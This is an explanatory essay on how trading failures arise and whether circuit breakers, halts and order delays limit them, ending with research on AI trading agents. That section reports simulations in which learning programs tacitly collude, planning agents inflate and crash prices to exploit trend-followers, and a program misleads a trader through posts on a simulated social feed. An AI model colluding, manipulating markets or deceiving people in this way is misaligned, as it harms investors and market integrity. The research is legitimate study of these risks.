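Virtu, a large high-frequency market maker, provides famous evidence that automated trading firms rarely fail. Virtu Financial's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014), written for investors before its stock market listing, reports one losing day in 1,238 from 2009 to 2013. Virtu Financial's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2015) extended the record to one losing day in 1,485.

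Virtu didn't achieve this by winning on almost every trade. In early 2014 it made about 3.2 million trades a day, and about half of them were unprofitable. Its trading income in 2013 averaged about $1.6 million a day, so it earned roughly 50 cents per trade. Suppose that trades are independent and that the result of each one has a standard deviation of $50. The standard deviation of the day's total is then

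$50 × √3,200,000 ≈ $89,000

and a losing day would have to be 18 standard deviations below average. Ordinary bad luck would practically never cause one. Trades on the same day aren't fully independent, and Virtu's daily income did vary more than this, but the basic reason for the smooth record is the same.

A loss therefore has to come from something that affects many trades at once or makes one position very large. Virtu's own chart of daily results fits this. From January 2009 to February 2014, Virtu lost money on only one day, in 2012. It earned at least $500,000 on every other day, and between $500,000 and $800,000 on 13 of them. The loss occurred because Virtu missed a special dividend on a stock, which threw off its model and cost it a seven-figure sum, according to the Bloomberg article *Virtu Never Loses (Well, Almost Never)*. Nobody could have estimated the size of such a loss from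 the other days' results.

There is a simple way to calculate how much a clean record can prove. If an event has a chance p of happening each day, and days are independent, the chance of seeing none in n days is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

so with no events in n days, the daily chance could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence. Virtu had no ruinous losses in 1,238 days, so the chance of one could have been up to 0.24% a day, or about one every 20 months. Its true risk was probably far lower, but the record alone can't show that. A firm would need 60 years without a ruinous loss to establish that such losses happen less than once in 20 years.

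Combining the records of 60 firms over one year would provide as many trading days as 60 years of one firm's records, but the results wouldn't be independent if the firms use similar strategies or depend on the same exchanges. Virtu's record also has a selection bias, because it comes from a firm that was preparing to sell shares to the public, which a trading firm that had already ruined itself would not be doing.

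Virtu's risk controls are more informative about severity. Its system froze any strategy whose revenue moved outside preset limits, even if it was making too much money. An unexpected profit can also be a sign that something is wrong. Barings' managers, for example, didn't question the high profits that Leeson reported from supposedly low-risk trading until it was too late.

### The search for error rates

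Researchers would need records that include small failures to estimate how often firms fail. The Prudential Regulation Authority gives a partial record for Citigroup's London business, with three incidents in the four years before the 2022 order.

In May 2018 Citigroup staff bought two million shares with no price limit but missed the matching sale, and the firm lost $2.7 million. In November 2020 a software update applied the wrong price limits to some orders and caused a minor loss. In May 2021 a program sent more than a million orders for one company's shares at about 600 a second, so it must have run for about half an hour. The exchange noticed before Citigroup did. An earlier software change had accidentally disabled the check for duplicate orders.

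The 2022 loss was about 18 times the 2018 loss, as one would expect if the distribution of losses had a fat tail. But four incidents are too few to estimate the tail's shape, and the regulator had selected them as evidence of weak controls.

Testing a firm's controls may reveal growing risk earlier than counting its losses. In June 2018, Citigroup's internal auditors judged 79% of the controls they tested in the relevant part of the business to be effective. In November 2020 the figure was only 61%, and 28 of the 31 controls in that audit were manual. The business had become more vulnerable well before the $444 billion order, though its losses until then had been small.

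Enforcement cases under the SEC's market access rule can't show what changed with automation, because the rule first applied in 2011 and regulators choose which cases to pursue. Banks pool anonymous data on operational losses, meaning losses from errors, fraud and system failures rather than from bad investments. These data include many losses that never reach the news, but they leave out independent high-frequency firms. They also group losses by cause, which makes a case like Citigroup's hard to classify, because a typing error, a missing data feed and a badly designed pop-up all contributed.

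Fame also biases the table's comparison of loss sizes. Frauds have to be enormous to become as famous as Leeson's, while a program fault that costs $38 million can attract attention because it disrupts a market or breaks a new rule. The table probably leaves out many more small human losses than small program faults, so human failures look larger on average than they are. The table shows that people could lose billions without a program fault, but it does not show whether firms fail more or less often than before automation.

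## Whether trading halts and slower access make failures smaller

Trading firms limit their losses by blocking orders. Exchanges try to limit crashes by halting trading in one security or the whole market, and some also delay certain orders. Halts slow a fall, and in London they seem to have kept trouble in one share from spreading to similar ones. But they don't reliably make a fall smaller, and hundreds of pauses at once can cause new price breakdowns.

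### How halts work

The US market-wide circuit breaker depends on how far the S&P 500 index has fallen since the previous day's close. A 7% fall stops trading in all US shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A 20% fall ends trading for the day, whatever the time.

Exchanges have had trouble choosing these levels. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and FINRA wrote with advisers from large trading and investment firms, gives the history. The first market-wide circuit breaker, in 1988, halted trading when the Dow fell by 250 or 400 points, then equal to 12% and 19%. Exchanges later raised these levels to 350 and 550 points, but share prices rose faster, and by October 1997 a 350-point drop was only 4.5%.

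On 27 October 1997, a drop of that size halted trading for 30 minutes. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff later noted that the Dow had fallen by 4.5% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and found little evidence that the market had run short of buyers.

In 1998, exchanges widened the levels that trigger trading halts to losses of 10%, 20% and 30%. In the Flash Crash of 2010, the Dow's loss peaked at about 9%, just short of the first level, which didn't apply after 2:30 p.m. anyway. In 2012, exchanges chose lower levels of 7%, 13% and 20%.

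Single securities have a separate system called limit up–limit down, which exchanges introduced in 2013. It sets a price band around a security's average price over the last five minutes. If a large company's share has averaged $40, the usual 5% band puts its lower limit at $38. If the cheapest offer to sell drops to $38, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues if, within that time, buyers take all the shares on offer at that price or sellers cancel their orders. Otherwise, the share's main exchange pauses trading everywhere for at least five minutes and then restarts it with an auction.

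These bands slow a price's fall more than they limit its size. The band moves to the new price after each pause, so a share that hit its lower limit ten times in a row would lose 40%. This would take at least 45 minutes, whereas Accenture's shares lost nearly all their value in three minutes in 2010.

### August 2015

The first market-wide fall under the new system came on Monday 24 August 2015, after heavy selling in Asia. SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35 a.m. Five minutes later it had risen above its opening price. These figures come from an SEC staff note that Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints.

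*Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) counted 1,278 trading pauses on August 24, 2015, compared with 39 on a typical day. More than 80% were in exchange-traded funds and similar products. Many of these products paused repeatedly, 79 of them at least five times. But 80% of them had no pauses, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

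About 20% of the funds fell more than 20% below Friday's close, but only 5% to 7% of company stocks did. A fund is a basket of securities, and an ordinary basket can't lose a larger percentage of its value than its worst holding does, so the prices of many funds must have fallen below the value of what they owned.

Market makers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns. Suppose a fund owns ten shares worth $10 each, and its price drops from $100 to $97. A market maker can buy the fund, sell the ten shares and keep the $3 difference, and purchases like this push the fund's price back up. But if trading in three of the shares has paused, the market maker can sell only seven, for $70. The other three have in effect cost $27, so the trade loses money if they reopen more than 10% below their last price. That was a serious risk on a morning when more than a fifth of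 S&P 500 companies fell by at least 10%. Short-sale restrictions, which limit sales of borrowed shares, also made the trade harder that day, when they applied to more than 2,000 securities.

Pauses in the funds' holdings can't be the whole explanation, because only about 220 of the day's pauses were in companies' shares. Many other shares opened late on the NYSE, but people could already trade them elsewhere. QQQ, a large fund that holds only Nasdaq-listed shares, traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37, even though all of them had opened at 9:30. The number of QQQ shares on offer at the best prices was almost 80% below July's level.

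Market makers gave other reasons for holding back. They worried that a market-wide halt would leave them stuck with what they had bought, and that exchanges would cancel some of their trades, as in 2010. Some firms' programs probably treated the extreme prices as faulty data and shut down. Other firms reached the risk limits that the SEC's market access rule requires, and couldn't send more orders until staff intervened. Limits that protect a firm from ruin can therefore leave the market with fewer buyers. These reasons come partly from interviews with market makers, who may prefer to blame the rules. Wilson and colleagues also wrote their report for the NYSE, which runs the exchange that lists most of the funds.

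The pauses also slowed the recovery. In the first 15 minutes of trading, a fund's price could move 10% before trading in it paused, but that limit narrowed to 5% at 9:45. A fund that fell 10% twice before then would pause twice on the way down, and four more times on the way back if it began to recover after 9:45. More than 60% of the day's pauses were for rising prices, and most of those came after 9:45.

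Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, compared 926 funds to find out which were most vulnerable to trading pauses, excluding funds that use borrowed money to magnify returns. The quarter of funds with the largest drops in waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest drops. The quarter most correlated with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as the least correlated quarter.

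Gerig and Murphy, who worked for the SEC, suggest that investors who want to leave the market quickly sell funds like these first. They also note that high-frequency trading is more common in such securities, but their data didn't show who was trading. Either explanation fits the pattern in joint jumps, where active trading in a security gives it little protection if many other securities are falling too.

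The market-wide halt didn't trigger, because the official index fell only 5.2%. Its publisher used Friday's closing prices for shares that hadn't yet opened on the NYSE. At current prices, SPY's holdings were down about 8% at the low, enough to trigger a 15-minute halt. A halt at 9:35 would have stopped trading near the low until 9:50. Without one, prices had recovered much of the loss by 9:40, so investors were probably better off.

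Exchanges have since fixed several of these faults. In *Traders, Start Your Engines*, ICI complained that each exchange reopened paused securities differently, adding to the confusion. ICI represents fund companies, so it had a reason to blame the exchanges instead of the funds. But the exchanges did later standardize much of the process. In February 2020 they also stopped doubling the price bands for some securities at the start and end of the day.

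### China's four-day experiment

China adopted a market-wide halt in January 2016, after extreme price swings the year before. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. According to *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017), the index reached both levels on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, hitting the second seven minutes after trading reopened. On 7 January it reached both again, and the whole session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

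The design resembled the American one of 1997. Its two trigger levels were close together, and reaching the second ended trading for the day. The first triggered a 15-minute pause, which was supposed to give people time to think. But anyone who hadn't yet sold could see that they might have only minutes to do so once trading resumed, and could reasonably decide to sell immediately.

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilize the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. This is plausible, but two days in a falling market don't show how far shares would have dropped without the rule. The clearest evidence against the halts is how quickly the index fell after the first one on 4 January.

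### The magnet effect

When traders expect a halt, they may rush to sell beforehand, pushing the price towards the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen and colleagues built a mathematical model in which it occurs even though nobody panics.

In the model, two groups of investors disagree about how much a stock will pay at the end of the day. The optimists borrow to buy more of it. While the market is open, the price is roughly an average of what each group thinks the stock is worth, weighted by wealth:

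P = w × P_pess + (1 − w) × P_opt

where P_pess and P_opt are the pessimists' and optimists' valuations and w is the pessimists' share of total wealth. The market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls below

(1 − α) × S₀

where S₀ is the opening price and α is the fall that triggers the halt, such as 0.07.

Once the market closes, nobody can adjust their holdings. An optimist still in debt might be unable to repay if the stock did badly, so optimists must pay off their loans before the close. To do that, they have to sell stock to the pessimists, who won't pay more than their own valuation, P_pess. The price therefore drops to P_pess when the market closes, even if the pessimists have very little money.

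For example, suppose optimists value the stock at $100 and pessimists at $90. If the pessimists hold half the wealth, the price without a halt is about $95, and a halt lowers it by $5. If they hold only a tenth, the price without a halt is about $99, and a halt lowers it by $9. A halt can thus do more damage when optimists hold most of the wealth.

Optimists can foresee this, so they start selling as the price approaches the threshold. Their selling raises volatility and makes the market more likely to reach the threshold within a given time than it would be without the rule. A regulator who uses old price records to choose the threshold will therefore underestimate how often trading will halt.

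In the model, a tighter threshold for halting trading makes very large gaps between the day's highest and lowest prices less likely, but medium-sized gaps more likely. Failures become smaller and more frequent, the reverse of what people say automation did. This is partly because a price can't fall while trading is halted. But the stock's value can still fall during the halt, and investors who wanted to sell bear that loss.

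The model leaves out most of the problems that halts are supposed to solve. Its investors have accurate prices, its market makers never run out of capacity, and nobody sells out of panic. The researchers left these problems out to measure the harm halts do. A halt in the model also closes the market for the rest of the day, as happened in China after a 7% fall, which is much harsher than a 15-minute pause.

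*Circuit breakers and market runs* describes a case in which halts help. Investors may sell today only because they fear needing cash later, when prices could be lower. If the need never arises, the early selling was wasteful, and a halt would have prevented it. But if investors need cash now, a halt stops them from getting it. The paper concludes that the best rule depends on which situation is more likely, and a regulator watching prices fall may be unable to tell.

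### Evidence for a magnet

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the model, adds a test with real prices. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the researchers used trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest halt. As the market got closer to a halt, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading became heavier and sharp drops became more likely than sharp rises, all of which is consistent with the model.

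The effect of a nearby halt is hard to isolate because a market close to a 7% halt has already fallen by nearly 7%, and volatility usually rises after large falls even where no halt exists. The ideal test would compare equally large falls with and without a halt nearby, but there are hardly any to compare. Between 2013 and the end of 2020, the S&P 500 was down 6% or more at some point on only five trading days, all of them between 9 and 18 March 2020. Evidence from very close to the threshold therefore comes mainly from that period.

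Studies of Chinese shares disagree about whether price limits pull prices towards them. Individual shares there have daily limits, which stop trades beyond a certain price but don't halt trading. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that the pull of a share's upper limit became six times as strong, on one measure, when the whole market came within 3% of a halt. This result comes from a small group of shares that were rising while the market collapsed, so it is weak evidence about panic selling. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports the opposite of a magnet effect. The effect may depend on the market and the type of limit, and evidence on daily price limits is a poor guide to the effects of market-wide closures.

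### March 2020

The US market-wide halt triggered four times in ten days in March 2020, as the Covid pandemic spread. It had triggered on only one day in the previous 32 years.

| Date | Start of halt | S&P 500's lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

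The mechanism for halting trading worked. Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But the Chicago exchange halted its futures by hand, after hearing of the halt on a conference call. It was about a minute late, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Price swings were unusually large just before each halt and subsided soon after trading resumed. The World Federation of Exchanges reports in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* that selling pressure eased and returns became steadier. Both reviews come from organizations that run or represent exchanges.

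Before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence here because three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, normally the most volatile part of the day. Trading would probably have been calmer by 9:50 a.m. even without the halts.

The halt on 18 March is a better test, since the market had been open for more than three hours and had been falling gradually. Before that halt, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was close to its January level for most types of security. After the halt, the index dropped from 7% to almost 10% below the previous close, then recovered nearly half of that loss. These figures don't show how much the halt contributed to either move.

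The working group also rejected the magnet effect for the 7% and 13% levels. It reasoned that if halts strongly attracted prices, the market should have continued to the threshold on days when it came close. On 11 March the index fell 6.1% and then turned around, and on 16 March it fell 12.2% without reaching 13%.

This is fair evidence against a very strong magnet effect, but two near misses can't rule out a weaker one that only makes a halt more likely. The four halts are also uninformative. On 16 March, for example, the index was down 7% one second after the opening because prices had collapsed overnight, so no one had time to see a halt approaching and rush to sell.

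Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without halts. The working group and Chen broadly agree that trading was orderly, but the group sees this as a success for the rule, while Chen doubts the rule was necessary. Chen proposes basing halts on direct signs of disorder instead of a price fall alone. Such a rule might have left the market open in March 2020, but traders would find it harder to predict.

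On all four days, the index fell further after the 15-minute halt. *Critical Market Crashes* reports that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987, yet their cumulative losses were among the largest. This doesn't show that the rules caused the losses, since countries with more fragile markets may also have adopted stricter rules.

The halts exposed a mismatch between shares and futures. Before three of them, E-mini futures had fallen by their overnight limit of 5%, so traders couldn't see how much lower the price would go. In October 2020 the Chicago exchange widened the limit to 7%. It also began reopening futures five minutes before shares after a market-wide halt, to give share traders a price to guide them.

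### A natural experiment in London

Halts usually happen on bad days, so it is hard to separate their effects from the effects of what caused them. In *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, Brugler and Linton (2014) partly solve this problem by using a random delay. When trading in a share pauses in London, the exchange holds an auction to restart it and adds a random delay of up to 30 seconds before the auction ends. The length of the delay is unrelated to the share or the news, so if shares with longer delays trade worse afterwards, the delay is probably responsible.

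Brugler and Linton used data from July and August 2011, a turbulent period. Longer delays after a price fall led to noisier prices in the paused share, but the length of the delay made no detectable difference after a rise. The harm didn't last long, and they think it may have come from a shortage of orders after the longer auctions.

The experiment gives unusually good evidence about cause, but only about the effect of slightly longer pauses compared with slightly shorter ones. A share might benefit from a pause and still do worse if the pause lasts 20 seconds too long. To measure the effect of pausing itself, the exchange would have to choose some falling shares at random and leave them unpaused.

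The researchers then studied how a pause in one share affected other large companies' shares, by comparing times when a share triggered a pause with times when one came very close but didn't. After a pause in a falling share, prices in the same industry became less noisy, and prices in other industries didn't change significantly. After a pause in a rising share, trading became heavier and noisier both inside and outside the industry.

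So when prices were falling, pauses seem to have somewhat harmed the paused share but somewhat helped other shares. Brugler and Linton suggest that removing the most volatile share for a while may break a chain reaction in which losses force traders who have borrowed money to sell other shares. This part of the study is less certain, because a share that nearly triggers a pause isn't quite the same as one that does. For instance, a determined buyer may have kept the first share from triggering a pause while also buying similar shares.

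Pauses may help to contain a failure in one share but worsen a failure that affects many securities at once. This could explain why the result seems to contradict what happened in August 2015, when pauses helped to spread trouble from shares to funds. When one London share paused, traders still had current prices for nearly everything else. On 24 August, hundreds of securities paused within an hour, and market makers in many of the funds needed prices for all of the holdings to know what a fund was worth. High-frequency traders similarly tend to dampen price moves in a single security and amplify moves shared by many.

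Another weakness of pausing trading on only one venue is that people can trade elsewhere. Before the Flash Crash, the NYSE could switch a fast-moving share from electronic trading to a slower manual auction, but many traders sent their orders to other exchanges instead. Some told regulators that seeing so many of these switches on 6 May 2010 made them think buyers were scarce across the market. The pause in sterling futures in 2016 may have discouraged currency dealers in a similar way.

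### Slowing orders down

If speed makes failures worse, slower trading should make them milder. The US exchange IEX delays all incoming and outgoing messages by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). *Dark Trading and Financial Markets Stability*, by Gonçalves, Kräussl and Levin, summarizes research that found lower trading costs and better liquidity around the time IEX became a full national exchange. That research concerns ordinary trading and does not show whether the delay makes crashes milder.

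Gonçalves and colleagues studied crashes directly, using an order type that Nasdaq introduced on 12 March 2018 for long-term investors who want to hide their intentions from faster traders. These orders are invisible to other traders and trade halfway between the best buying and selling prices. At first, each order had to wait half a second before it could trade, and could then trade only with others of the same type. In May 2020 Nasdaq cut the wait to ten milliseconds.

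The researchers looked for mini flash crashes in the shares of 1,342 companies from 2018 to 2020. They divided each share's trading day into short intervals, with lengths based on how actively it traded, and found the largest price move in each interval. They counted a move as a crash if it was more than seven standard deviations above that share's average for the day. Shares that used more of the delayed orders in a given week tended to have fewer crashes. These shares also had more visible orders near the market price, but a wider gap between buying and selling prices.

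The 2020 change, which shortened the delay, helped distinguish between two explanations for the fall in crashes. The benefit should have weakened if it came from the delay, but not if it came from hiding orders. The researchers concluded that the delay mattered more.

There are reasons to doubt that delayed orders prevented crashes. They made up only about 1% of Nasdaq's trading, and the researchers saw little change in the number of crashes when the order type was introduced. Investors also choose when to use delayed orders. If patient investors prefer calm weeks, those weeks will have more delayed orders and fewer crashes, even if the orders do nothing. The researchers tried to correct for this by using the popularity of delayed orders among companies of similar size, but a calm market could affect all of those companies at once. The change in waiting time also came soon after the Covid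 panic, when much else was changing.

The delay also applies only to people who choose it, so it doesn't slow high-frequency traders. The study therefore can't show what would happen if exchanges slowed all trading.

More importantly for large failures, Gonçalves and colleagues excluded any crash that came within a two-minute window of crashes in at least 25 other shares, reasoning that one exchange's order type could hardly affect such events. They kept 30,942 of the 221,005 crashes they had first identified, or 14%. So even if delayed orders do prevent crashes in single shares, the result doesn't extend to the joint crashes that seem to have become more common.

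### How halts distort the record

Halts also make it harder to test whether failures became rarer but larger. If a share drops 5% and pauses, nobody can observe how far it would have fallen without the pause. For this reason, Gerig and Murphy counted pauses instead of measuring price falls. Brugler and Linton show that the same problem biases a common method of studying price limits.

An invented example shows how the distortion can work. Suppose that 1,000 sharp falls of at least 1% happen in a year and that their sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent of 2. Then 40 exceed 5%, and 10 of those exceed 10%. Now suppose that a pause splits each of those 10 into two falls of between 5% and 10%, one before the pause and one after. A researcher who measures price changes minute by minute will count 50 falls above 5% and none above 10%.

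| | Without pauses | With pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Falls above 5% | 40 | 50 |
| Falls above 10% | 10 | 0 |

Failures appear to have become smaller and more frequent, although investors have lost just as much. Comparing each day's lowest price with the previous close instead would show no change. Long-run counts that span 2010, when automatic pauses in single shares began, should therefore use both measures.

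Leaving out the days with halts doesn't solve the problem, because those days are often the most severe. The UK regulator's study of flash events, for example, excluded any move that triggered a trading halt. That made sense for studying how people trade while a price is falling, but it removed the cases that would show how bad such falls can get.

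## AI trading agents: experiments and regulators' warnings

An AI trading agent is a program that learns its own strategy or plans its trades with a language model, instead of following rules that people wrote. Central bankers worry that many such agents could react the same way at the same time, which would make failures broader. Almost all the evidence for this comes from simulated markets.

### What firms use in late 2026

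The selling program in the Flash Crash of 2010 and the faulty program at Knight Capital in 2012 both followed fixed rules. People can choose bad rules, but they can read them and work out what they will do in a falling market.

With a learned strategy, people choose the goal and the data, and the program works out the rule. Tobias Adrian, head of the capital markets department at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026) that high-frequency strategies already rely heavily on machine learning in liquid markets such as shares and currencies. But "machine learning" covers many uses, and a firm might use a learned model only to predict the next price move and fixed rules to set the size of each trade.

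Language-model agents can read news, reason about it in words and then decide what to trade, but few firms seem to let them trade on their own. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She cited a practitioners' review from the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body.

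In November, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that traders did not expect AI agents to take up trading soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an obvious interest in believing this, and Breeden warned that the situation could change quickly.

Language-model agents are therefore very unlikely to explain the crashes and long-run trends of earlier years. Learned strategies may have contributed, but none of the trading records identify them.

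### Programs that learn to collude

When two traders both know that a share is too cheap, buying more of it makes the price rise faster and reduces their profit on each share. They would earn more if both bought less, but each can gain by buying more while the other holds back.

Suppose a share trades at $100, two speculators know it is worth $112, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. To keep the arithmetic simple, both pay the final price.

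| | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 each |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 each |
| One cheats | 4,500 and 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) modeled a market with informed speculators, then replaced the speculators with programs that learn by trial and error. The programs earned more than they would have by competing, even though they had no agreement, communication or intent to collude.

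Programs of this kind commonly use a method called Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much action a is worth in situation s, and updates it after every trade:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × best Q in the next situation)

Here r is the profit just earned, α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and γ is the weight on future profits. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another.

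Dou and colleagues found two ways for such programs to end up colluding. One is a price trigger. If the price rises more than it would with both programs holding back, they trade aggressively for a while, which punishes whichever one bought too much. In the example, cheating earns an extra $2,250 once, while each later round of competition costs the cheater $2,000, so two rounds of punishment make cheating unprofitable. This works only if other people's orders don't move the price much. A cheater raises the final price by $1.50, which would go unnoticed if those orders regularly moved it by $5.

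When prices are noisy, the programs collude because they learn badly. The profit on a large order depends more on luck, so a few unlucky results can make large orders look worse than they are. The program then rarely tries them again and never gathers the results that would correct its mistake. When it overestimates an action, it keeps choosing that action, and the results correct the estimate. Both programs end up placing small orders, as if they had agreed to.

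Itay Goldstein, one of the researchers, argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026) that testing each algorithm separately is not enough, because each one learns from a market made up partly of the others. That is a good reason to run simulations, but it also limits what they can show, because simulated programs can try the same situation repeatedly, while a real firm loses money on each failed experiment and its rivals change their programs.

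Collusion does harm mainly on ordinary days. According to slides by Goldstein (2026), it lowers liquidity and makes prices less informative. In the example, the price moves only half of the way to the share's true value when both speculators hold back, instead of two-thirds. Lower liquidity could also deepen a later crash, since the same sale would move the price further, but the collusion result doesn't itself show this.

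### Programs that plan ahead

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, by the same three researchers, is more directly related to crashes. It studies speculators who anticipate how their trades today will change the market tomorrow. They trade alongside trend-followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs whose ability to correct prices is limited.

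The programs learned to buy together until they created a bubble, then sell together, which caused a crash-like reversal. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes this as manipulation of the trend-followers. To see where the profit comes from, suppose that every 1,000 shares traded move the price by $1, and that trend-followers trade 500 shares for each dollar the speculators have just moved it.

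| Step | Shares | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Speculators buy | 5,000 | $105 |
| Trend-followers buy | 2,500 | $107.50 |
| Speculators sell | 5,000 | $102.50 |
| Trend-followers sell | 2,500 | $100 |

The speculators pay $102.50 a share on average and receive $105, so they earn $12,500, which is what the trend-followers lose. The price starts and ends at $100, and no news explains the moves in between. This would look like a flash event in a count of extreme price moves.

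The scheme works only if trend-followers keep falling for it. Real trend-followers might stop after enough losses, and a well-funded arbitrageur could end the bubble early by selling at $107.50. The study shows that planning programs can discover this strategy in a simulated market, but not that anyone has used it in a real one.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on language-model trading agents, describes an experiment in which a learning program controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social feed. The program learned to mislead a trader who followed sentiment through these posts, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

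### Three kinds of agent on crypto data

Agents with different goals may fail in different ways. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of agent on hourly prices of the crypto-assets AAVE, Ethereum Classic and SUI from March 2024 to February 2026. Every hour, an agent could move half its money into or out of the asset. All three kinds earned a reward for profit relative to recent volatility, minus trading costs and a penalty for holding the asset during a market crash.

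The researchers then changed the reward to produce different behavior. "Rational" agents lost points for volatility and frequent trading, "manipulators" gained points for trading often, and herd-followers gained points for holding more after prices rose and less after they fell. The researchers counted an hour as stress if the agent's own strategy lost more than 2%.

Herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest episodes of stress, and manipulators had the fewest but longest. The manipulators' losses therefore seem to fit the "rarer but larger" pattern. But each agent traded alone and could not move prices, so even the "manipulators" could not manipulate the market, and the result concerns agents' losses rather than market stability.

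The evidence is also thin. The pilot used one training run per configuration and about 1,750 hours per asset, and the researchers compared the results by eye. The manipulators' long episodes were most visible in a single stretch of about 50 hours. On two of the assets, one version of the rational agent learned never to invest. The three assets are not independent tests, because all three fell by more than 2% in 18% of the hours when any of them did. Aldridge and colleagues present the pilot as a source of hypotheses.

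### How herding could make falls rarer but longer

A follow-up by the lead researcher lets the agents move prices. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, starts from a very simple market in which the price change in one period is

r(t) = β × (+1 if the last change was a rise, −1 if it was a fall) + news

If herd-followers dominate, β is positive. If traders who bet against the latest move dominate, it is negative. When news follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, an unbroken run of falls lasts an average of

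1 / Φ(−β/s)

periods, where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. The table compares β = s with β = −s over 1,000 periods.

| | Herd-followers dominate | Their opponents dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Periods in which the price falls | 500 | 500 |
| Average length of a run of falls | 6.3 periods | 1.2 periods |
| Number of separate runs | 79 | 421 |

Both markets have the same volatility, and the average falling period is equally bad in each. So the average run of falling periods takes the price 5.3 times as far down in the herding market, but there are only about a fifth as many runs. Falls can become rarer but larger without any change in volatility. A regulator who tracks only volatility or the number of bad hours would miss this change, and would need to check whether one period's direction predicts the next.

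The real crypto prices from the pilot show little sign of such herding. One test divides the variance of two-hour price changes by twice the variance of one-hour changes, which gives a ratio above 1 if moves tend to continue. The three assets had ratios of 1.010 to 1.017, not reliably different from 1. In Aldridge's model, a ratio of 1.017 would make runs of falls less than 2% longer than with no feedback. Herding could still matter during short periods that don't show up in a two-year average.

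In Aldridge's model, profit-seeking agents join the herd because betting against it loses money unless something outside the market anchors the price. This extends a 1990 result by De Long and three co-authors about speculators who amplify trends. Joining is more profitable when others join too, so the outcome depends on how many agents follow the herd at the start. In one simulation, a group that began with 15% of agents following the herd ended with about 1%, while one that began with 40% ended with 98%.

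Market makers take the other side of trend followers' trades because they earn the gap between buying and selling prices. But if too much money follows the trend, their losses exceed that income and they all leave at once. In Aldridge's example, they leave when trend-following money reaches 0.51 units and return only after it drops below 0.21. Their sudden withdrawal has a modest effect, lengthening the average run of price falls from 3.0 periods to 3.4. High-frequency traders also tend to stop absorbing sales when many shares fall together, though nobody has shown that they do so for the reason in this model.

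### Whether language models follow the crowd

Hansen, who presented Federal Reserve research on the question, defines herding as disregarding private information to follow the market. Herding can be sensible. Suppose a share is equally likely to be a good or a bad purchase, its price is fixed, and each investor gets a private tip that is right two times in three. An investor who sees two others act on tips to buy should buy too, even with a tip to sell, because the odds are still two to one that the share is a good purchase. But later investors can learn nothing from that purchase, so a crowd can go wrong after only a few bad tips.

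In the Federal Reserve experiments, language-model agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. When explicitly told to maximize profit, they could still herd when herding was profitable. In a separate test called Fin-Bias, models copied analysts' ratings when their input included them, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*.

These results do not necessarily conflict, because an agent can ignore what other traders do and still make the same trades if it reads the same ratings or runs on the same model. Giving each agent a separate tip tests whether agents copy each other, but not whether they share a source of error.

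Even a moderate amount of shared error matters. If n agents each place orders with a standard deviation of q shares, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' orders, the standard deviation of their combined order is

q × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

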